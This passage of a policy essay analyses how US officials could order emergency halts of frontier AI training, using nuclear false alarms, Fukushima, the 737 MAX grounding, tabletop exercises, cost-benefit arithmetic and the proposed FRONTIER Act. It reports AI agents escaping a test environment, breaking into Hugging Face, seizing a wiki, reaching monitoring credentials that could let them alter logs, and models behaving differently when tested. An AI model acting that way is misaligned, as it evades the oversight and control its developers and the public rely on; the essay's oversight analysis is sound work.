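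The National Security Archive dates the call to November 9, 1979, and traces that day's alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes how operators' screens showed what looked exactly like an all-out attack. The operators had some reason to rule out a local fault, because other command centres had the same picture. But the National Security Archive's *False Alarm*, a memo to Carter, explains that the system automatically sent its warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, so all the screens repeated the same mistake. In an AI emergency, Commerce, the FBI and the NSA could likewise all repeat one mistake if they each brief the president from the same developer's log.

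In 1980, junior officers did not have to wait for the president before taking precautions against a possible missile attack. On the evening of March 14, the Soviet Union test-fired missiles in its far east, and early tracking suggested that one of them might reach Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo held by the National Security Archive, the bomber force changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. At 9:32, the president's airborne command post began to roll, and duty officers opened a conference call to assess the threat. They ended the call five minutes later, after seeing that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. In June, computers produced two false warnings days apart. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some bomber crews started their engines after the second, but officers dealt with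 it without a conference call.

Relatively junior people could tell crews to start their engines, because the crews could switch them off again. Only the president could order a nuclear launch. With authority divided this way, a false warning only used some fuel and disrupted the crews' sleep.

Officials can reasonably halt a training run on much weaker evidence than a nuclear launch would require, because a mistaken pause wastes time and money, whereas a mistaken launch could kill millions. But the evidence may be harder to check. NORAD could check its computers against separate radars and satellites, while officials deciding whether to halt a training run may have only the developer's own records.

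### The prime minister at Fukushima

Japan's nuclear accident of March 2011 shows what can happen when a head of government gets drawn into running the response. When an earthquake struck on March 11, sensors automatically shut down the three operating reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant almost at once. But nuclear fuel stays hot after a shutdown, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami knocked out the power for the cooling pumps.

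The plant's owner, TEPCO, reported an emergency to the government at 4:45 p.m. Only the prime minister, Naoto Kan, could formally declare one, and he did so at 7:03 p.m., after asking about the legal basis and attending a scheduled meeting with other party leaders. At 8:50 p.m., Fukushima prefecture told people within two kilometres of the plant to leave, without waiting for a national evacuation order. Kan widened the zone to three kilometres 33 minutes later.

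Kan distrusted what TEPCO was telling him. The next morning he flew to the plant and pressed its manager, Masao Yoshida, to release steam from reactor 1 before the pressure burst it. Yoshida's staff were already preparing to do this, working in the dark without power and in dangerous radiation. A Japanese parliamentary commission later criticised the visit for taking up managers' time and confusing the chain of command.

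The clearest failure came that evening, when a TEPCO executive guessed at Kan's wishes and nearly stopped the only measure that was helping. Workers had begun pumping seawater into reactor 1 at 7:04 p.m. to cool it. Kan did not know they had started and was still asking his advisers about the risks. He had never forbidden the pumping, but the executive, who was at Kan's office, phoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the prime minister had not approved it. Yoshida quietly told his staff to ignore what he was about to say, then loudly ordered a stop for head office to hear.

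Early on March 15, Kan also went to TEPCO's headquarters because he believed the company meant to abandon the plant. He told its executives that withdrawal was out of the question and set up a joint command centre there. Whether TEPCO planned to withdraw everyone is still disputed, but an official below him, such as a junior regulator, could hardly have settled the matter in one visit.

A paused training run is much easier to keep safe than a shut-down reactor, because idle chips do not need continued cooling. Fukushima resembles the harder case in which AI agents have already escaped and engineers have to keep working after the run stops. There the president could help by deciding how much risk and expense to accept and by making the company cooperate, but he should not choose which servers to disconnect.

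### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that delegating authority to an official does not always produce fast action. On Sunday, March 10, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, another nearly new 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, had clear legal power to ground the model by himself.

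After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on Monday and the European Union on Tuesday. Boeing's chief executive phoned President Trump on Tuesday to vouch for the plane, and that evening Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, still said the agency had found no basis for grounding it. On Wednesday, satellite data and wreckage linked the crash to the earlier one, and Canada grounded the model. That afternoon Trump announced an American grounding, and the FAA issued an emergency order, signed by Elwell, that stayed in force for 20 months.

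Trump's announcement had no legal effect, but it left the public unsure whether the regulator or the president had decided. The same confusion would have been more damaging if the plane had been made by a foreign manufacturer or a company the president disliked.

Elwell wanted data before acting, which is a respectable position for a regulator, but he effectively had to choose between doing nothing and declaring America's best-selling airliner unsafe. He might have been more willing to order a 72-hour grounding on Monday to examine the satellite data, because that would have been a weaker claim about the plane's safety. This is speculation, but it suggests that officials need a modest option if they are to use delegated authority early.

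The AI case is harder than the 737 MAX case because no foreign regulator will shame the US government into acting over a model that exists only inside one company's data centre. Foreign regulators could judge the 737 MAX for themselves, since airlines around the world flew it and the crash was public. Halting a training run should be easier than grounding a plane in another respect, because it doesn't disrupt passengers' travel.

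### What crisis exercises have found

Governments have never faced quite this decision, so researchers ask people to rehearse it. RAND, an American research organisation, runs the largest published series of these exercises, called "Infinite Potential." Girven, who works on the series, wrote in October 2025 that RAND had held 52 sessions over the previous year, using nine scenarios. Each session lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who usually act as cabinet members advising the president.

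RAND ran the most relevant scenario, "Robot Insurgency," four times in 2025, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the results. Players first hear that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

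Players could not settle who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan; if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in containing it. They could not do both, but they found steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and cutting off data centres that might be compromised. This is a good argument for letting somebody order a short halt before the government has an explanation.

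The players got stuck again on how to carry out a shutdown. In all four sessions they wanted to switch off machines that might be infected, but they did not know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. By the second half they were discussing options ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They concluded that the government needed a plan before the crisis and did not have one.

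European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each exercise, fifteen to twenty senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the model's developer. Because there was no agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and were reluctant to act against a company they had publicly backed.

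Two more RAND scenarios bear on how fast to act. In one, China launches a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI, and an American company then says it has built it. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Players who expected the first country with human-level AI to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures that would bypass the government's normal procedures. In the other scenario, an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran it ten times with 119 participants, who debated whether to restrict AI models or target the people likely to misuse them.

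Governments have taken part in other exercises too:

- In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day of AI security scenarios with a think tank, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.
- In July 2026 members of the US House weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.
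- The US Army asked technology companies how to defend its networks against AI attacks that outpace human defenders, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

The scenario closest to a halt decision comes from *Responding to the Unknown*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Players had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company.

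These games are weak evidence of what a real president would do. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, and current or former government officials filled only 17. Players had no career or money at risk, and no chief executive called the president during the game. RAND also chose what players would worry about when it wrote the scenario. The European sessions used RAND's method too, so their agreement with the American ones is weaker confirmation than it looks. Most importantly for this question, a committee decides in the cabinet format, so the games cannot show whether a lower official would have done better.

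Games are more reliable at exposing gaps. If former senior officials don't know who can shut something down, a real cabinet probably wouldn't either.

### Matching the official to the length of the halt

Higher officials bring more legitimacy and a wider view, but they take longer to reach. Longer halts do more damage if they are mistaken, so it makes sense to save the president's attention for halts where a mistake would do serious damage. The shorter and more reversible the halt, the lower the official who should be able to order it. Sliney's order and the bomber crews' starting their engines both fit this rule.

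In the United States the rule might look like this. The table is a proposal and does not describe current law.

| Longest halt | Who may order it | What it may cover | What they need | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | A named duty official, such as the head of CAISI or a deputy | Training of one model, and the cluster's internet connection | A credible report and a few written lines of reasons | It lapses unless the Secretary of Commerce extends it |
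| 14 days | The Secretary of Commerce | Also internal use and deployment of that model | Findings from government testers and a reply from the developer | It lapses unless the president extends it |
| 90 days, renewable | The president | Several models or developers | A full assessment that includes the other departments' objections | Each renewal needs fresh findings |

The time limits are judgement calls with some basis. The decision in the invented Saturday-night case took 12 hours, so with a one-day limit the duty official's order would not run out while staff were still looking for a cabinet member. Fourteen days is how long the government took in June 2026 to let the first organisations back onto Anthropic's Mythos model. In the Saturday-night case, a provisional order could have gone out at around hour 5, after Commerce had questioned the developer, instead of hour 12.

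The length of a halt is only a rough guide to how reversible it is. Deleting a model's weights takes seconds and may be impossible to undo, so no duty official should be able to order it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use could hurt people within an hour, so the table leaves decisions about deployment to the Secretary. Stopping agents that have already escaped may destroy evidence the FBI is using, so the duty official should have to call the FBI first if there is time, and should have to tell the developer to preserve logs and checkpoints.

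A duty official could evade the 24-hour limit by issuing one order after another, so the rule should bar the same official from halting the same run twice on the same facts. The president could cancel a lower official's order at any time, but the order should otherwise remain in force until it expires.

Timidity is harder to prevent. One remedy is to make the duty official report a decision not to halt as promptly as a decision to halt, with reasons. That would make it harder to put off the decision until it is too late. Ten minutes before Flight 93 crashed, two senior FAA officials were discussing whether to send fighters, but nobody at FAA headquarters ever asked the military for them. The Secretary should also appoint these officials formally and by name, because the Constitution requires formal appointment for anyone who exercises significant federal authority. A developer's lawyers would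 certainly check whether the official who ordered a halt had been properly appointed.

The developer should operate any automatic halt, because the government cannot monitor a training run closely enough to do so. The developer's software could suspend a job as soon as an agent gains access that nobody gave it. Someone outside the team running the job should then have to approve the restart, and the job should stay suspended if the company cannot reach that person.

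## Deciding on incomplete evidence

A duty official with the power to order a 24-hour halt would have to judge whether a report of danger is credible. In the first hours, nearly everything the official knows about the training run will come from the company running it. The official can still decide sensibly by comparing the harm a halt might prevent with the losses it would cause. A short halt can be justified on that basis even when the danger is probably not real.

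### What an official could know within hours

The first evidence of an emergency will often be a test result. The developer has usually run the test itself, on its own checkpoint, and graded the answers with its own software. Repeating the test may take only hours, but if the same people use the same software, they will tend to repeat any mistakes.

Logs record the commands that agents ran, the connections they opened and often the reasoning they wrote. OpenAI says it now watches that reasoning much more closely, according to Fortune (2026). Logs are better evidence than a company's summary of them, but agents may be able to tamper with the systems that produce the logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*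 (2026). An official should therefore ask early whether the agents could have altered the logs.

The developer's engineers can explain a strange log entry in minutes, but their employer loses time and money if the government stops the run. The developer's admissions therefore deserve more weight than its reassurances. Developers don't always volunteer bad news. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki site only after Reuters reported the takeover (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Developers can also be wrong in good faith, as OpenAI's on-call staff were about the June 27 alert.

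CAISI, the government's testing center, could give a second opinion, but it would need the checkpoint and the records from the developer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the evaluation group METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

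Outside evaluators already working inside the company could answer faster. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access," according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that these give less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do this kind of work itself, but the timeline of the incident supports its argument.

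Outside evaluators see only what the company shows them, and the company may control what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An official deciding whether to halt training would need the unredacted version, and an agreement that lets evaluators share it with the government in an emergency. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an official who saw it would sometimes still be unsure whether to halt training.

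The main evidence that does not pass through the developer is the cloud provider's traffic records and, after an attack, the victim's logs.

### Comparing the harm with the cost

A simple rule from cost-benefit analysis is to halt the run if

p × r × L > C × d

- p is the chance that the run will lead to a disaster if nobody stops it.
- r is the share of that danger that the halt would remove.
- L is the loss if the disaster happens.
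- C is the cost of the halt per day.
- d is the number of days.

The left side is the expected loss that the halt would prevent, and the right side is the cost of the halt. Suppose the disaster is a cyberattack that would cost $1 billion, the halt would certainly prevent it (r = 1), and each day of the halt costs $10 million. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, idle chips would account for about half of that daily cost, and the developer's lost time would account for the rest. These figures are illustrative.

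If a disaster would cost $1 billion, a three-day halt costing $30 million is worth ordering when the chance of disaster is above 3 percent. A 45-day halt would cost $450 million, so the chance would have to be above 45 percent. An official who puts it at 10 percent should order the short halt but not the long one.

The break-even chance changes a great deal with r and L:

| Assumptions | 3-day halt | 45-day halt |
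|---|---|---|
| $1 billion loss, r = 1 | 3% | 45% |
| $1 billion loss, r = 0.5 | 6% | 90% |
| $1 billion loss, r = 0.2 | 15% | Never worth it |
| Same loss plus 1,000 deaths, r = 1 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Same loss plus 1 million deaths, r = 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0045% |

The value of r is easy to overlook. Setting it at 1 assumes that somebody will find and fix the fault before training resumes. If the same run restarts unchanged three days later, the halt has only postponed the disaster, and r is close to zero. It is also low if the order stops the wrong thing, as when agents have already copied themselves to machines outside the cluster.

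Finding and fixing a fault may take much longer than three days, but the government need not commit to a long halt at the start. Suppose that three days are enough to establish with certainty whether a run is dangerous, and that a dangerous run needs another 42 days of repairs. The first three days cost $30 million, and the other 42 cost $420 million but are needed only if the run is dangerous. At a 10 percent chance of danger, the expected cost is $30 million plus a tenth of $420 million, or $72 million, against an expected saving of $100 million. Ordering all 45 days at once would cost $450 million for the same saving. Halting in stages therefore breaks even at about a 5 percent chance of danger, compared with 45 percent for the single long order. Three days will rarely bring certainty, so the real break-even point for a staged halt would be somewhat higher, but the difference is still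 a strong argument for short orders that a more senior official can extend.

The last two rows of the table value each death at $10 million, somewhat below the figures American regulators use. With 1,000 deaths, the loss comes to $11 billion, and a three-day halt is worthwhile at a chance of about 1 in 370. With a million deaths, as in a pandemic, it is worthwhile at a chance of 3 in a million.

A threshold of 3 in a million is too low to be useful in an emergency. Nobody can be that sure that any frontier training run is safe, so officials applying it would have to stop all of them. That may justify regulating all such training more strictly, but not an emergency halt to one particular run. To decide on a halt, officials need to judge how much more dangerous that run is than an ordinary one.

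A halt can also cause large losses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that sound policy has to weigh AI's potential benefits as well as its risks. If AI research is bringing medical treatments closer, delaying it also leads to deaths, and C should include them. This loss is probably small for a three-day halt at one company, but it could be enormous if the whole industry stopped for years.

### How often an alarm is false

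The rule needs a value for p, and people tend to overestimate it after a bad test result. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs but also wrongly raises an alarm on 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Dangerous runs | Safe runs | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
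| Runs with one alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Runs with a second, independent alarm | 81 | 250 | 24% |

An alarm from a test that is 90 percent reliable thus means only a 1.8 percent chance of danger, because safe runs are so much more common than dangerous ones that most alarms are false. With a $1 billion loss and r = 1, that chance is too low to justify even a three-day halt. A second independent alarm would justify three days but not 45. If 1,000 lives are at stake, one alarm is enough to justify the three-day halt.

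The 24 percent figure assumes that the two tests are independent, and two tests of one model rarely are. They may use the same checkpoint, similar questions and the same grading software. If the first test raised a false alarm because the software scored confident nonsense as a working recipe, the second may well do the same. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 2,500 safe runs would have two alarms, and a run with two alarms would have only a 3 percent chance of being dangerous. A second test adds much more if it works differently, for example if a biologist reads the model's instructions and judges whether they would work.

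Tests can also all miss a dangerous model for the same reason. Apollo lists "evaluation awareness" among the limits of outside testing, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A dangerous model that did this could pass every test. If the test caught only 30 percent of dangerous runs instead of 90, a pass would reduce the chance of danger only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,360.

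The result also depends on the assumed rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, a single alarm would mean a 15 percent chance of danger. The right figure depends on what counts as dangerous. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so misbehavior in general is not rare. But nobody has enough cases to estimate how often misbehavior leads to a billion-dollar loss.

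A training run's observed actions are usually stronger evidence of danger than its test scores. Safe runs often do badly on a test, but they seldom open connections to forty outside machines. If 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, and 90 percent of dangerous runs but only 1 in 1,000 safe runs open such connections, then a run that opens them has a 47 percent chance of being dangerous.

Worrying behavior by an AI model may still have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such behavior, observes that researchers who looked closely have largely found benign reasons for it. This matters a lot for deciding whether a model has harmful goals, but much less for deciding whether to stop it for three days, because a model can do damage without such goals. OpenAI's agents, for example, were only trying to complete a test when they broke into Hugging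 Face.

### What a halt buys when rivals continue

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developer intends) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

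The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay could erase much of one company's lead but postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because Anthropic's other research and its competitors' training would continue in the meantime.

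If each of those 42 days cost the illustrative $10 million, postponing dangerous capabilities by one day would cost between $140 million and $210 million. Whether a day is worth that much depends on what people do with it. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose of making this particular model safer and harder to steal. If the company succeeds, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones nothing else.

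Restricting internal use might slow progress more than delaying pretraining would. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that if the 14-day wait applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The comparison with pretraining is not quite fair, because the wait would apply to one new model after another, while the pretraining delay happens once.

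Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result does not independently support Lifland's. They say waiting periods have a modest effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

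These estimates are a good reason to doubt that halting one company can do much to slow AI overall. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, similarly argues that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

But when a halt targets one run because that run's own behavior is dangerous, r can be close to 1 even if every rival continues at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Competitors' training did not affect whether that model would escape again.

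The fault may also affect other runs. In August, OpenAI slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). If several runs share a weakness in those systems, stopping one leaves the others exposed. Given the similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta, an official who halts one developer's run should also ask other developers whether their runs have the same weakness.

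A dangerous capability falls between these cases. Suppose a checkpoint can help a novice make a pathogen, and a competitor is three months from building a model that can do the same. Halting the first run prevents whatever harm its model would have done in those three months. It prevents more only if the government uses the time well, for example by getting the competitor to add safeguards before its own model can do this.

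### The objection that the numbers are invented

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows p or L for a training run, and that multiplying guesses makes them look more scientific than they are. A secretary could set p at 5 percent or 1 percent depending on whether they already want a halt. The objection is strongest when the possible loss is huge, since almost any value of p will then justify a halt.

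However, officials who refuse to use numbers still have to make the same assumptions, and they may not notice which one they disagree about. Suppose two advisers both see a 20 percent chance of an attack that does $1 billion in damage, and a three-day halt would cost $30 million. One thinks the agents are still inside the cluster, so a halt would remove 90 percent of the danger, an expected saving of $180 million. The other thinks the agents have already copied themselves elsewhere, so a halt would remove only 10 percent, an expected saving of $20 million. Without these figures, the advisers might spend an hour arguing about how dangerous the agents are, even though they agree on that. The figures let them see that they need to find out where the agents are running, and the cloud provider's records might help.

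The rule also leaves some things out. For example, a developer that loses three days to a false alarm may be slower to report the next one, and C doesn't include this effect unless somebody adds it. A law should not use the formula as its trigger for a halt, because lawyers on both sides would argue for the values that suited them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Lifland agrees that the government should have the power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. Lifland is probably right, but officials can at least make those calls less secretive by writing down their assumptions.

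Ranges convey uncertainty better than single figures. CAISI might put p between 2 and 20 percent, for example, and the note to the official deciding on the halt should name CAISI as the source. If a three-day halt is worthwhile at both ends of every range, the official can sign the order without waiting for better estimates. If the answer changes within a range, staff know what to ask the developer next.

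## Writing the order: what the proposed laws would require

An official who wants to order a short halt needs a law that allows it, and Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Several bills would create this power, but only the FRONTIER Act would clearly let the government stop the training of a model that nobody outside the company has used. The halt could last up to 45 days before a judge could review the evidence. Despite its name, the AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to training in most cases.

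### Where the bills stand

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. The sponsors developed it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Rep. Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September, Kelley reported. Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the same week as the FRONTIER Act. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

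The three newest texts are only days old. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan has released a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revised FRONTIER Act would still let the government block dangerous models. The clauses and time limits below come from the July text.

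The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then, so the 2026 texts may matter mostly as first drafts for the next Congress.

### What the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop

The Secretary of Commerce would sign the order. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, the official who would receive incident reports, but would not have to follow the Under Secretary's advice. The order would require a finding that a model's development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping someone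 develop a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is not imminent. For example, a checkpoint that could help a novice make a pathogen next spring presents a foreseeable risk today. This low bar suits a short halt, which can be worthwhile even when the chance of disaster is only a few percent. But a developer would ask the courts to give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, and some judges might agree.

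If the bill's definitions had applied to the Fable jailbreak in June, they would have both helped and hurt Anthropic. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available," and Anthropic had found that cheap models gave the same help. However, the bill's separate exclusion for public information applies only when someone could get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so Anthropic could not have claimed that exclusion by pointing to other AI models.

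The Secretary could restrict only part of the work. For example, an order could ban one group of people from using a model, or let a training run continue only while its cluster has no internet connection. This power would give officials a clear legal basis for some of the middle options that now require the developer's consent.

The bill would also close some obvious ways around an order. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows of it and works with the developer on the suspended activity, which should include a cloud provider. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order would also cover any later model that the developer trains largely on the named model's outputs, and any model that it makes by modifying the named model's weights, so the developer could not resume the run from a checkpoint under a new name.

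A run in its first weeks might fall outside the bill, though. The U.S. House text defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large run may take about a month to pass that number. If the Secretary halted the run on day 10, the developer could argue that no frontier model existed yet. The government would reply that the bill covers companies that have "initiated the training of" a frontier model, and that a power over development makes little sense if it begins only when development is mostly over. The government would probably win, but adding "or is in training" to the definition would avoid the argument.

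### The FRONTIER Act's clock

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to respond. If the Secretary decides there is no time for this, the developer must receive the reasons in writing with the order. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

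The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold the hearing and decide. A provisional order ends 45 days after the developer receives it, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the halt going, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

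The dates depend on what the developer does. The table counts from the day the developer receives the order and assumes that the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide.

| | Developer asks for a hearing on day 1 | Developer asks on day 10 | Developer never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing decision | Day 31 | Day 40 | None |
| When a final order can begin | Days 31–38 | Days 40–45 | Days 11–45 |
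| End of the halt without a final order | Day 38 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Latest end of the first final order | Day 128 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

The Secretary has a reason to meet the 30-day deadline, because there can be no final order until the developer receives its decision. If the decision were more than a few days late, the halt would end.

No court may review a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, except on a constitutional claim. After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The court can set the final order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but the halt continues during the case unless the judge suspends it. The halt could therefore last 45 days before any judge considered the evidence.

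Under this wording, if the Secretary let the provisional order expire, there would be no final order, and so no court could review the evidence for the halt. A Secretary with a weak case could stop a company for six weeks and then drop the matter.

Before the courts get involved, the developer's main protection would be the hearing. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. In federal contracting rules, that phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer, and the bill doesn't require that person to come from outside the department.

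These features could cause constitutional trouble. In 1981, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous surface coal mine before its owner had any hearing. The Court relied partly on how quickly the owner could get one, since officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might wait 30 days for an answer from the department that stopped it. A developer would argue that this is too slow to count as due process, and the bill does let courts hear the claim that the section itself violates the Constitution. If the developer won, it is unclear how much of the halt power would survive. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, complains that it has no severability clause, the standard sentence that keeps the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down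 part of it.

The 45-day limit also discourages short halts, because the Secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same work unless the facts are materially different. This rule sensibly prevents endless renewals. But if a Secretary ordered a 72-hour halt, let it end and then wanted another week to finish the tests, they would need new facts or a full final order. The cautious choice would be to order all 45 days at the start. The bill could fix this by letting the Secretary extend a short order, with new reasons each time, up to a total of 45 days.

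The public might never hear of a provisional order, since the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Congress would get a copy within three days. Temporary secrecy is reasonable while staff are still securing a model against theft, but it would also help a Secretary pressure a company quietly.

### The only route, even for the president

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President," may limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute could authorise such an action unless it expressly referred to the Act's emergency-order section. An action taken without this authority would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

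Without this clause, the rest of the section would not protect developers much. Export controls let Commerce act against Anthropic by letter in June, without a published finding, a hearing or an expiry date. A Secretary who could choose between such a letter and an order with a 45-day limit would usually send the letter. The clause would also settle most of the constitutional argument about presidential power. A president who halted a run by other means would be acting against the express will of Congress, which is the president's weakest legal position under *Youngstown*.

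The clause also has drawbacks, because it would leave the decision with one person. If the Secretary had a conflict of interest or was too timid to sign, no other official could act instead. The president could fire the Secretary and have an acting Secretary sign, but that would be awkward in an overnight emergency. The bill does not expressly let the Secretary delegate the signature to a duty official, and a developer would argue that the phrase "vested in the Secretary" forbids it.

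It could also cover actions its drafters probably did not intend. Suppose that AI agents are attacking hospitals from a developer's own data centre, and the FBI gets a warrant to seize the servers. The seizure would limit the developer's internal use of a model, and the danger would be a large part of the reason, so the developer's lawyers might call it an unauthorised halt. A sentence exempting criminal investigations would fix this.

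An administration might get around the clause by giving a different reason, because the clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the ground for acting. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services might obtain Anthropic's models. He could send much the same letter under the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic would have to prove that the stated reason was not the real one.

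On balance, the clause seems worth keeping because officials could otherwise avoid the time limit. But Congress should name a second official who can sign when the Secretary cannot be reached or has a conflict of interest.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

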